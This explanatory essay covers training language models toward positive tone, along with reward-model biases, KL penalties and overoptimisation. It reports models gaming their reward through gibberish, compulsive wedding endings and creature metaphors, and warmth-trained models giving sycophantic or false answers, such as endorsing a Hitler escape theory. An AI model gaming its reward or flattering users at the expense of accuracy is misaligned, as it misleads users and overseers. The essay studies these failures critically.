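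This kind of caution makes sense when one of the standards is avoiding harm, but it is less clearly desirable for happy stories. Pessimistic scoring would reject the grinning arsonist, but it would also mark down a joke that half of readers love and the rest find silly. The model would probably end up writing pleasant but rather bland stories.

Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models don't usefully indicate when annotators disagree. The models favoured one reply about as strongly on pairs that divided the annotators as on pairs where everyone agreed. This is partly because standard training uses only the majority's choice, which treats a three-to-two vote the same as a five-to-nothing vote. But the problem persisted when the researchers trained on every annotator's judgement. Their own reward models, which also predict distributions, were better at distinguishing contested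 pairs from agreed ones. They improved a standard measure of that ability by 0.16, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

These methods can detect a disagreement, but developers still have to decide what to do about it. A developer who learns that annotators are split over the arsonist can rewrite the instructions, train separate models for different readers or apply an explicit voting rule. A developer who saw only an ordinary reward score would not know that this choice was needed.

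### What reward models reward in practice

Researchers can also analyse a reward model's scores to find out which features of a reply earn a high one. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) audited a public reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project, that had trained on the same Anthropic dataset. They used GPT-4 Turbo to label the replies for 19 features. Two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, were "target" features that the training was meant to reward. The other 17, including positive sentiment, were "spoiler" features that a reward model might learn to reward by accident.

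The researchers then estimated how much each feature added to a reply's score with the others held constant. Harmlessness had the largest effect, raising the score by 2.09 points, whereas it had lowered the score by 0.85 before the model was trained on the dataset. Positive sentiment was also among the five features that raised the score most. It was an unwanted influence here, but it was the whole target of OpenAI's 2019 reward model.

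To test whether tone could change which reply the reward model scored higher, Revel and colleagues had another language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different style while keeping the meaning. They looked only at replies whose labels for helpfulness and harmlessness had not changed. Of the features they tracked, only sentiment had a statistically significant effect. The odds that the reward model would switch to scoring the rejected reply higher rose by 13% when the preferred reply became less positive, and by 12% when the rejected reply became more positive. (The paper's sentence on the second result refers to the chosen reply, but its notation refers to the rejected one.) These effects are small. Before any rewriting, the reward model's scores disagreed with the human choice on 26% of pairs, and the replies in many of those pairs were probably too similar for the human choice to mean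 much.

The effect of tone on a reward score is hard to measure because happy and unhappy texts also differ in other ways. If the negative replies in a dataset contain more typos, a simple comparison will count the effect of the typos as an effect of tone. Asking a language model to rewrite a reply with the opposite tone does not fully solve this, since the rewriting tends to correct the typos too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) therefore rewrites every reply twice, first to the opposite tone and then back, and compares the scores of the two rewrites. Both have had their typos corrected, so the remaining difference in score should come from tone. This works if the rewriting makes similar incidental changes in both directions, and if those changes affect the score independently of tone.

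Reber and colleagues used this method on several leading reward models and found that simple comparisons had exaggerated the effect of length and understated the effect of sentiment. A developer who relied on simple comparisons could therefore work on correcting a bias towards long replies while missing a larger one towards cheerful replies.

In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every token in their vocabularies, up to about 256,000 of them, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" In one of the smaller models, the top answers included "love", "felicity", "wonder", "hope" and "joy". Across the models, scores distinguished more finely between positive words than between negative ones. This pattern reversed when the researchers asked a negative question, so the models'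 sensitivity to positive words depends on the wording of the question.

The bottom of the list contained slurs and words for violent crimes, as it should, but also "blacks" and "pathologist". Several models gave low scores to words for groups such as gay people and Jews. Christian and colleagues suggest that this may be a side effect of training against harmful text, in which such words often appear. TextBlob had a similar fault when it scored "I am a blind person" as negative. The ten models also differed considerably, even those from the same developer, so two reward models with similar aims and benchmark results can differ in what they reward.

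Later audits confirm that style affects scores, though not always through tone. *Reward Auditor* (2025) reports that stylistic changes to replies disrupt reward models more often and more severely than changes to prompts do. *One Bias After Another* (2026) finds that scores also depend slightly on how closely a reply's style resembles that of particular language models. Some researchers now treat a preference for positive tone as a defect by definition. The benchmark that *BiasReducer* (2026) uses to test reward models lists sentiment as one of seven superficial biases, along with length, assertiveness and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of accuracy). That is sensible when a cheerful reply and a neutral one have the same content, but tone is part of the content when the request is to cheer somebody up.

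*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model designed to make such biases visible from the start. The model scores a reply on a written list of behaviours and combines the scores using a weight for each behaviour, much as an annotator must weigh Tom's mood against the events. The researchers fitted these weights to preferences that Gemma, an open model from Google, expressed when following Anthropic's constitution for Claude. The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight for sycophancy was positive. An ordinary reward model could have learned the same bias without anyone noticing. Because the researchers could see the weights, they could fit a second version in which undesirable behaviours could not raise the score. This only works for behaviours on the list, although the model is also less able to learn a bias that the list does not represent.

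## What optimisation does to the score

With a reward model in hand, Ziegler and colleagues could have trained GPT-2 simply to earn the highest scores it could. Instead they charged the model for writing differently from the way it wrote before. The quantity that training actually maximised was

*R*(*x*, *y*) = *r*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log [*π*(*y*|*x*) / *ρ*(*y*|*x*)]

where *x* is the excerpt, *y* is a continuation and *r* is the reward model's score. The original model would write *y* with probability *ρ*(*y*|*x*), and the model in training writes it with probability *π*(*y*|*x*). If training has made a continuation ten times likelier, the logarithm is about 2.3, and the model loses 2.3*β* points for writing it. Averaged over everything the model writes, the logarithm gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.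 Researchers therefore call the charge a KL penalty. The unit of divergence is the nat.

The best possible model under this rule has a simple form:

*π*ₒₚₜ(*y*|*x*) = *ρ*(*y*|*x*) exp(*r*(*x*, *y*)/*β*) / *Z*(*x*)

The optimal model, *π*ₒₚₜ, gives each continuation its original probability times exp(*r*/*β*), divided by the total of these products, *Z*(*x*), so that the probabilities add up to 1. Solving this formula for *r* and substituting the result into the formula for *R* turns the average of *R* into *β* log *Z*(*x*) minus *β* times the KL divergence between *π* and *π*ₒₚₜ. Training cannot change *Z*(*x*), and the divergence is zero when the two models match and positive otherwise, so the average is highest when *π* matches *π*ₒₚₜ.

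Ideal training therefore only reweights what the original model might have written. It cannot introduce a sentence GPT-2 would never have produced, but it can make a very rare sentence common if the score is high enough. Real training falls short of this ideal. In a test with a small GPT-2 and a known reward, the researchers found a significant gap between the trained model and the ideal one after two million continuations, the number used in their main experiments. Longer training closed most of the gap.

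### The penalty as part of the request

The penalty has technical uses, such as keeping the model's text close to the kind the reward model learned from. But for the story tasks, Ziegler and colleagues also call it "an important part of the task definition", because they relied on it to keep the stories coherent and on topic. The full task was therefore to write a continuation that annotators would find happy and that was plausible by the original GPT-2's probabilities. That model was trained on BookCorpus and nobody judged plausibility directly, so the people who wrote those books in effect decided what counted as a coherent story.

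The paper prints samples from a model trained without the penalty, using the Amazon-review classifier as the reward. The openings describe a woman's love for a man, a quarrel over somebody's clothes, and uncertainty about whether a man was on an aircraft that exploded. The model continued all of them with "! These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" The classifier rated this sort of text 99.97% likely to be positive. The researchers also tried rewarding varied output, but this just produced more varied gibberish, including the phrase "Love this ride". A reward model trained on human choices would probably have had a similar weakness, since its annotators had never seen text like this either.

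Researchers still have to decide how strong the penalty should be. In OpenAI's tests, a model that could move further from the original earned higher scores but wrote less naturally. Runs with the same *β* also sometimes ended up at very different distances. For the happy stories, the researchers therefore chose a distance of 10 nats and let the software adjust *β* during training, raising it by up to 2% at a time if the model had moved too far and lowering it if the model was too close. For vivid description they chose 6 nats. The annotators had no say in these distances, which determined how much plausibility the model could give up for happiness.

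The researchers also gave a fixed score of −1, whatever the mood, to any continuation with no full stop in roughly its last third. They describe this as a crude way to make continuations end like sentences. It also meant that a continuation gloomy enough to score below −1 would have scored higher without a full stop in that last third.

### How a rare happy ending takes over

To illustrate the formula, suppose GPT-2 can continue a story in only three ways. It writes something neutral 90% of the time, something mildly happy 9.9% of the time and a wedding scene 0.1% of the time. The reward model scores these 0, 2 and 5 respectively.

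With *β* at 1, the neutral text keeps its weight of 0.90, since exp(0) is 1. The mildly happy text gets 0.099 × exp(2), or about 0.73, and the wedding gets 0.001 × exp(5), or about 0.15. Dividing by the total of 1.78 gives the wedding a probability of about 8%. With *β* at 0.5, the exponents double and the weights become 0.90, 5.4 and 22.0, so the wedding's probability rises to about 78%.

| Continuation | Score | Original model | *β* = 2 | *β* = 1 | *β* = 0.5 |
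|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0 | 90% | 76% | 51% | 3% |
| Mildly happy | 2 | 9.9% | 23% | 41% | 19% |
| Wedding | 5 | 0.1% | 1% | 8% | 78% |
| Divergence from the original (nats) | – | 0 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 5.2 |

The annotators' judgements are the same in every column. At *β* = 1 the model is noticeably more cheerful and only occasionally writes about a wedding, which is probably what most people would mean by "more positive". At *β* = 0.5 it writes about little except weddings. A gap in score measures only how reliably annotators choose one text over another, but training uses it as an amount of value to trade against plausibility.

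A limit on divergence does not rule this out. If a model writes only one kind of text, which originally appeared with probability *p*, and keeps the original proportions within that kind, the divergence is log(1/*p*). Writing only about weddings would give a divergence of log(1,000), or 6.9 nats. OpenAI's 10 nats would let a model write only a kind of continuation that it originally produced once in 22,000 tries. Each wedding scene could still be perfectly fluent, since the relative probabilities of different wedding scenes would not change.

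### The wedding parties

Something like this apparently happened at OpenAI. The account is second-hand and comes from Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the 2019 paper. *Mysteries of mode collapse*, an online post about models whose outputs become nearly uniform, retells it under the heading "Inescapable wedding parties". Researchers had accidentally trained a GPT model too hard against a reward model for positive sentiment, and its stories ended up at a wedding party whatever opening they gave it. The transition usually made sense, but in at least one case the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

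There is no published account, so we don't know how large the model was, how strong the penalty was or how many stories anybody read. But the anecdote fits the mathematics well. A likely explanation is that the reward model was a weak predictor of sentiment that gave weddings much more confident scores than other happy events. A wedding would then be the highest-scoring ending for any story, however it began. The section break fits too. Books often contain section breaks, so a penalty based on the probabilities of book text is small when the model changes the subject that way.

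A single wedding scene is also a reasonable answer to the annotators' instructions. The model's fault is only obvious to someone who reads several of its stories, but a reward model scores one continuation at a time, so it can't penalise a wedding for appearing in many of them. The published happy stories, where seven of nine continuations include a smile, may be a mild case of the same problem.

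### The same formula with the sign reversed

The programming error that made GPT-2 write only sexually explicit text flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. A reversed penalty would reward the model for straying from ordinary language, which should produce gibberish. Ziegler and colleagues' account makes sense if the flipped reward was the whole of *R*, which includes the penalty. The penalty's sign would then have flipped twice, leaving the model to maximise −*r* minus the usual penalty. The ideal model for that objective is proportional to *ρ* exp(−*r*/*β*), which is fluent text with the lowest scores available.

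If the example included a fourth kind of continuation, explicit text with an original probability of 0.01% and a score of −6, ordinary training at *β* = 0.5 would practically eliminate it. With the sign reversed, explicit text would make up about 95% of the output.

Before the error, readers would hardly have noticed the rule against explicit text in the model's output, because a model that rarely writes such text looks much the same as one that never does. Nobody could have worked out from a smiling constable that propriety was part of the score. The reward model combined happiness and propriety in a single number, and the two could be told apart only when training pushed towards low scores. A developer who wanted sad stories could not get them by reversing this score and would have to ask annotators a new question.

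The researchers suggest borrowing a remedy from Toyota, whose factory workers can pull an "Andon cord" to stop the production line. A similar device would let any annotator halt a training run that was going wrong, whereas annotators could otherwise only choose among continuations, not object to all of them. The device would only help if annotators read the model's output during training. The happy-story model could be trained without this monitoring, because judgements of the original model's text were enough.

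### Goblins in a playful style

Optimising for a tone can also spread habits much smaller than a change of subject. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces how ChatGPT's models began using goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming until use increased more sharply with GPT-5.4.

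ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which was instructed to be a playful mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin", nearly 80 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT's output. OpenAI then compared outputs for the same task with and without creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with creature words higher.

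The habit spread beyond the Nerdy setting. Training applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without them. OpenAI concludes that the style transferred, and describes a loop that could have strengthened it. Later fine-tuning examples included text written by the models, so a habit rewarded in one round of training became an example to imitate in the next. OpenAI found many creature words in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples, including "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon". GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

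This is OpenAI's account of its own models, and two rates that rise together could have a common cause. Still, the audit of the reward and the search of the fine-tuning data both support the explanation, which makes it fairly convincing. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so the company added an instruction to suppress goblins in Codex, its coding tool.

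Here "playful" had the role that "positive" had in 2019, and again the model produced something nobody had asked for. A KL penalty would have done little to prevent this. Suppose that a model mentions goblins in one response out of 10,000 and training raises this to one in 100. Users would see goblins a hundred times as often, but the divergence would be less than 0.04 nats, compared with the 10 nats that OpenAI allowed in 2019. The penalty measures how improbable a change is under the original model, which often doesn't predict whether people will notice the change or mind it.

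### The rise and fall of the true score

Researchers call it overoptimisation when optimisation keeps raising a measured score after the quality it stands for has stopped improving. In his textbook chapter *Over Optimization*, Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting. An overfitted model has learned its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones, whereas an overoptimised model scores better even on new examples, but the score no longer tracks what people want. He gives the flattery of a 2025 GPT-4o update as an example.

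Measuring this with people would take an enormous number of judgements. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, whose scores they defined as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to ordinary instructions. They trained smaller reward models on the labels, optimised a language model against each one and recorded both scores. The smaller models' scores kept climbing, while the gold score rose and then fell.

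They found that in reinforcement learning, the gain in gold score fits the formula *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*), where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks when log *d* = *a*/*b* − 1. A simpler method, best-of-*n*, generates *n* answers and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Its gain is *d*(*a* − *b d*), which peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*). The researchers chose this second formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000.

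Larger reward models and more comparisons made the fall less severe. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. OpenAI got good results for its happy stories with only slightly more comparisons than that, but judging mood is presumably easier than judging answers to all kinds of instructions.

Gao and colleagues link the curve to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, and distinguish two of its causes. If the score contains random error, optimisation partly selects text that scores too high by chance. Under ordinary assumptions about the error, this makes the real gain smaller than the gain in score but never turns it into a loss. The loss mostly comes from text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where patterns that held in that data break down. For example, mentioning a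 constable's smile once can make a story happier, but mentioning it in every sentence makes the story unnerving.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the language model had moved from its starting point, whether or not a KL penalty had slowed it down. The penalty therefore gave no benefit over stopping training early. They warn that this result could depend on their settings, and Lambert writes that a higher penalty does reduce overoptimisation at a given distance.

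Methods that skip the reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula described models trained directly on preferences, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for length, one of the best-known biases, changed the trade-off but did not stop overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

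In all these experiments, another model supplied the true score. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out a further gap between what annotators choose and what people intend. The experiments therefore can't show whether annotators' choices would match what people mean by "more positive".

### When even a small divergence is unsafe

Keeping a model close enough to the original does not always make it safe, although the 2022 curve suggests that it does. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) that this fails when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. Some policies then earn an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no divergence from the original model, while being no better than it.

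Suppose one text in a million has a mistaken score of 10,000. A model that writes it 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before gains about 100 points on average without writing any better, and its divergence from the original model is about 0.08 nats. But if the errors are independent of true quality and light-tailed, so that huge ones are vanishingly rare, the text provably keeps getting better as the penalty gradually weakens.

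Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of texts, some random and some written by a language model. Most results looked light-tailed, though one was ambiguous. They also searched for texts with unusually high scores. Using the best one they found 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, and the text was so improbable that this would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence. They proved that the catastrophe is possible but did not observe it in either model.

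The reassurance has limits, because no search could cover every text, and errors in real reward models are probably not independent of quality. The researchers also discuss holding divergence at a fixed target, as OpenAI did with its happy stories. They think that with heavy-tailed errors this would probably leave true quality about where it started. One defence is to cap the reward, which seems sensible for happiness because few readers need a story to be happier than those that already exist.

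### Moderate optimisation and fresh judgements

A developer could reply that these failures come from optimising too hard against an old reward model, and that moderate training with fresh judgements usually works. The 2019 happy stories were a success, which supports at least the first claim. A developer doesn't need the ideal model for a given *β* if a modest step towards it is already a clear improvement.

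Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) try to work out how large a modest step is in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They derive a limit on the true gain that is roughly proportional to √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the divergence allowed from the original model. Once *K* exceeds log *M*, more divergence adds no benefit and risks overoptimisation, so *K* should grow only with the logarithm of the data. On the simplest version of the formula, going from 5,000 comparisons to 20,000 raises the attainable gain by about 8%. This agrees with a 2019 OpenAI comparison in which judges were almost evenly split between happy-story models trained on those two amounts, though it was not designed to test the formula.

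Aouad and colleagues checked the dependence on *M* with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. The predicted curve fit well, although a plain logarithm fit about equally well for their smallest reward model. They have not yet tested it on human preferences or on a language model that is being trained, only on choosing or reweighting answers from an existing one. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) instead uses repeated human ratings of the same items to predict, before any optimisation, how much people will gain from small steps to raise a given score.

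Other researchers would rather improve the reward than restrict the model. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a "last-resort hedge", because it limits the damage from a bad score without correcting the score. The paper notes that some recent large training runs use no KL penalty. Its clearest example is a run that used rule-based rewards for reasoning, but no comparable rule can check whether a story is happy. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) objects that the KL penalty also limits what a model can learn, and proposes steering training towards text on which the reward is accurate.

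Developers can repair the score more directly by having annotators judge the model's new output as it changes, then retraining the reward model on those judgements. Gao and colleagues estimate that dividing a distance *d* into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds *b d* log *k* to the final true score. They assume, though nobody had checked, that the constants stay the same from round to round, and the extra rounds do not recover what is lost to random error. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) examines how to use a limited number of true judgements to repair the score before optimisation begins. It cites work that locates the harm among high-scoring outputs that the original model rarely produces. The wedding scene above is one such output, and an annotator who sees only the original model's text might never come across one.

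In the 2019 experiment, judges of the happy stories split evenly between a model trained on judgements of the original GPT-2's output and one trained on new judgements collected throughout training. On Reddit summaries, they preferred the model with fresh judgements 64% of the time according to the results table, and 71% according to the introduction. Collecting judgements continuously was hard to manage, because by the time Scale identified a careless annotator, that person's picks might already have gone into the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting judgements in batches instead, and freezing the reward model while the language model trains.

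Fresh judgements correct a reward model that wrongly predicts what annotators would choose. They don't help when annotators choose something the designers did not want. The summariser that copied whole sentences was trained with fresh judgements throughout, and annotators kept preferring the copies. Fresh judgements might not have fixed the wedding model either. An annotator asked to choose the happiest of four wedding scenes would pick one, and would have no way to report that the story had been about a police station.

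## How positive tone relates to aligned behaviour

Even if every step of training worked and a model reliably wrote whatever readers found most positive, people could still ask whether its output was any good. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore used questions like this to argue against defining "good" as some other property, such as being pleasant. If "pleasant" and "good" meant the same, asking whether a pleasant thing is good would be as pointless as asking whether a bachelor is unmarried, yet we can sensibly ask it. Likewise, "positive" does not mean "good", because we can sensibly ask whether a positive reply is good.

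Philosophers still dispute how much Moore's argument proves. Words with different meanings can refer to the same thing, as "water" and "H₂O" do, even though people once sensibly asked whether water was H₂O. So the difference in meaning between "most positive" and "best" doesn't rule out that the most positive replies are always the best ones. A single counterexample does rule it out, and there are many in medicine.

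For example, a woman pastes a biopsy report on a breast lump into a chat and asks what "invasive carcinoma" means. A cheerful reply congratulates her on getting checked and tells her she has every reason to feel great. A blunt reply says, "It means cancer. Call your doctor." A kind reply says, "I'm sorry. It means the lump is cancer and has grown into the tissue around it. Many people are treated successfully, and your doctor can tell you how far it has gone. Is anyone with you?"

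The cheerful reply is the most positive of the three and easily the worst, because after reading it she may not call her doctor. The kind reply contains the same bad news as the blunt one, so its sentiment is still fairly negative, but it is warmer. Warmth is how much a model's replies lead users to infer friendly, well-meaning intent. Sentiment and warmth usually go together in small talk, but not when the facts are bad.

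The developer could instead ask for the most positive reply that is also true. This is clearly better, but only because the reply must now be true. Even then, a reply could mislead a patient by quoting only the best survival figures.

### A narrow word and an empty one

Developers usually describe a good assistant in broader terms than "positive". Anthropic's researchers used the phrase "helpful, honest and harmless" for their early assistants. These criteria work much better in the biopsy example, because honesty rules out the cheerful reply and helpfulness favours the kind reply over the blunt one. However, they also leave more to interpretation, since a reply could be considered harmful either for frightening a patient or for not frightening her enough.

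"Aligned" is broader still. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) compares it to what political theorists call an empty signifier, a term that people can rally around because it has no fixed meaning and each group supplies its own. Almost everyone agrees that AI should be aligned with human values, but the agreement ends when somebody has to write instructions for annotators. One study in the paper's survey asked people how far an edited reply improved on the original "in terms of alignment with human values", without defining alignment or the values.

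Kirk and colleagues sort training data by whether its creators name specific traits and whether they define those traits. In Anthropic's early data, traits were named but not defined, while in OpenAI's happy-story task one trait was named and partly defined. So "positive" is much better specified than "aligned", even though it has at least five readings. Annotators asked to pick the "most aligned" continuation of the ferry story would first have to decide whether to judge Tom's arson, the quality of the prose or the effect on readers.

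Kirk and colleagues accept that the charge of emptiness has limits. People disagree about alignment mostly in marginal cases, and annotators probably assume without being told that a model should not help anyone destroy life or property.

A well-specified target can also be the wrong one. Kirk and colleagues note that broad questions can pick up "unknown unknowns", behaviours that matter but nobody thought to list. For example, an annotator who is asked which reply to the biopsy question is better can reject the cheerful one for a reason the instructions don't mention, but would have to choose it if asked which is more positive.

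### The cost of leaving things out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study this kind of omission mathematically. In their model, a person values several attributes of the world, but an AI system's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the system can increase one attribute only by reducing another. They prove under what conditions optimising any incomplete objective indefinitely makes total value arbitrarily low.

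The system gains nothing from an attribute that is not in its objective, so it keeps taking resources from that attribute as long as doing so increases the included ones. If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum.

In an invented example, a reply has 10 units of space to divide between cheer, *c*, and accurate information, *a*. The training objective includes only cheer, but the reply's total value to the reader is ln *c* + ln *a*. Each extra unit of either is therefore worth less than the one before, and the total value falls without limit as either approaches zero.

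| Cheer (the objective) | Information | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | −2.30 |

Optimising for cheer helps at first, since the original reply was too dry. Past the halfway point it does harm, and the total benefit can fall without limit. The curve resembles the one that Gao and colleagues found for overoptimised reward models, but the cause is different. Their reward models measured quality imperfectly, whereas this objective measures cheer perfectly, so better annotators or more comparisons would not help.

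The result depends heavily on its assumptions. If total value were *c* + *a*, it would stay at 10 however the reply used its space. If a friendly tone took nothing away from accuracy, there would be no trade-off. A developer who stopped at 5 units of cheer would have improved the reply. The review page for *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), which NeurIPS accepted, records a concern about how well the results apply to current real-world settings. One reviewer was interested in a more hopeful part of the paper, which gives conditions under which optimising only some attributes still increases total value.

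Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest letting the objective refer to the full state of the world, or letting the person update it over time. The second remedy resembles collecting fresh judgements during training, except that the person must be free to change the question as well as the answers. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) places their result among work on a third remedy, limiting how hard a system optimises. The KL penalty limits optimisation crudely, but because it applies to every kind of change, it gives some protection to attributes that nobody listed.

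Adding whatever is missing from the objective may never make it complete. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares reward functions to contracts, which cannot cover every situation, and argues that perfect reward specification is "routinely not possible". People who sign an incomplete contract can expect a third party, such as a court, to fill the gaps later. "Helpful, honest and harmless" is incomplete too, but it leaves out far less of what matters in a reply than "positive" does.

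### Why train for one quality at all?

A narrow target is still useful for testing a training method, because its failures are easy to recognise. When every story ended at a wedding, anyone could see that something was wrong, even without a theory of value. If the target had been "aligned", the researchers would first have had to agree on what counted as a failure. Kirk and colleagues observe that desired traits are easier to specify for a model with a narrow use, such as creative writing. Success on such a test is limited evidence about harder targets, because many readers who can judge whether a sentence is happy could not judge whether an explanation of a biopsy is accurate.

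Positivity can also be one part of a larger target. The kind reply to the biopsy question is better than the blunt one, so an objective that ignored tone would leave out something valuable too. The theorem does not argue against rewarding cheer when the objective also rewards accuracy. A developer would still have to decide how much accuracy, if any, to give up for a kinder reply.

All of this assumes that training can change a model's tone without changing much else. Two studies published in April 2026 tested that assumption in different ways.

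### Training models to be warm

In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, 2026), Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher retrained Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite each of the 3,667 replies to be warmer without changing its meaning or factual accuracy. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train the models to imitate the rewritten replies, whereas OpenAI's 2019 model learned from a reward.

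To check that the models had become warmer, the researchers used an automatic measure based on GPT-2. It compares the probability GPT-2 assigns to a text after an opening such as "My friend said" with the probability it assigns to the same text after "The stranger said". Human raters also judged the retrained models' replies to be warmer.

The researchers then tested the models on 500 questions each about general knowledge, common misconceptions and medicine, and 125 about conspiracy theories. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its marking against human judgements. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. Warmth training raised errors by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. After controlling for differences between models and tasks, the average increase was 7.43 points.

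The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* gives the example of two versions of a model that were asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original answered that he killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm version called the subject an "intriguing piece of history" and claimed that declassified American documents supported the escape theory.

Ibrahim and colleagues also added personal remarks to the questions, or a wrong answer that the user claimed to believe.

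| What the user added | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.43 |
| A remark about how much was at stake | 7.42 |
| A remark about the user's relationship to the model | 6.55 |
| Admiration or deference, one kind of relationship remark | 5.24 |
| An emotion | 8.87 |
| Sadness, one of the emotions | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

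These figures come from several statistical models with slightly different baselines, so small differences between rows mean little. The increases for sadness and false beliefs are large enough to matter. A sad user with a mistaken idea about medicine needs an accurate answer more than a quiz player does, and the warm models' disadvantage was greater with such users.

The paper's abstract reports a much larger effect, with error rates 10 to 30 points higher in the warm models. No task average reaches 10 points, and nothing in the table above reaches 13. The main text doesn't explain where the range comes from. It presumably describes particular models under particular conditions, since the results varied widely. In a chart of each model's losses by type of remark, the scale runs to 25 points for Qwen-32b but is marked only to 6 for GPT-4o. So "10 to 30" cannot be the typical effect on every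 model, although Oxford's summary repeats it without qualification. The 7.43-point average is a fairer summary, and it is still a serious loss. Relative to each task's original error rate, errors rose by 60% on average.

### Was warmth the cause?

Retraining can damage a model in ways unrelated to tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues looked for other explanations for the effect. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that Llama-8b lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. The warm models also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. Their replies were shorter, averaging 734 characters rather than 877, but controlling for length reduced the effect only from 7.43 points to 6.99.

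In the most informative check, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten to be cold, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. These models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions. Instructing the original models to be warm, without further training, also tended to reduce accuracy, but by a smaller amount and less consistently.

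This is good evidence that the style of the training replies mattered. It doesn't completely isolate warmth, since the cold replies were also more direct and concise, and either quality might protect accuracy. The rewriting may also have softened some facts despite the instructions. The researchers compared 50 of the rewritten messages with the originals, a sample that could easily miss occasional changes.

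Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn the trade-off between warmth and correctness from people. People who want to seem warm often soften hard truths or avoid contradicting each other, so a model trained to imitate warm language may learn to do the same. Annotators who reward warmth over correctness could reinforce this.

The researchers also acknowledge that companies may use more sophisticated training, and that messages combining a personal disclosure, emotional cues and a factual question may be fairly rare. Their questions had clear right answers, unlike much of the advice people want from a companion chatbot. The paper is therefore evidence about a common, cheap way of making models warmer, which many small developers probably use, and weaker evidence about the largest companies' assistants.

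Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, reply that the study needed a more basic control, a model trained on the same conversations with the replies unchanged. They trained three small models this way on 15,870 conversations from the same source, and others on warm versions. Llama-8b's score on common misconceptions fell from 74% to 65% whether the replies were warm or unchanged. Its mathematics score fell from 39% to 25% with the unchanged replies, but rose to 41% with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause of the declines was a mismatch between long, varied conversations and short test questions.

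Their control is a useful addition, but it doesn't refute the earlier result. They used nearly ten times as many conversations, which gave training more opportunity to overwrite what the models already knew. All their retrained models had about 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Ibrahim and colleagues had already found that their smallest model was the most fragile. The mismatch also can't easily explain why larger models trained on cold versions of the same conversations kept their accuracy. Training those larger models on the unchanged replies would help settle the dispute.

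The reply is even less relevant to sycophancy. Before any retraining, the three models resisted the user's opinion only about 4% to 6% of the time on Shi and colleagues' test, so warmth could hardly have made them much worse.

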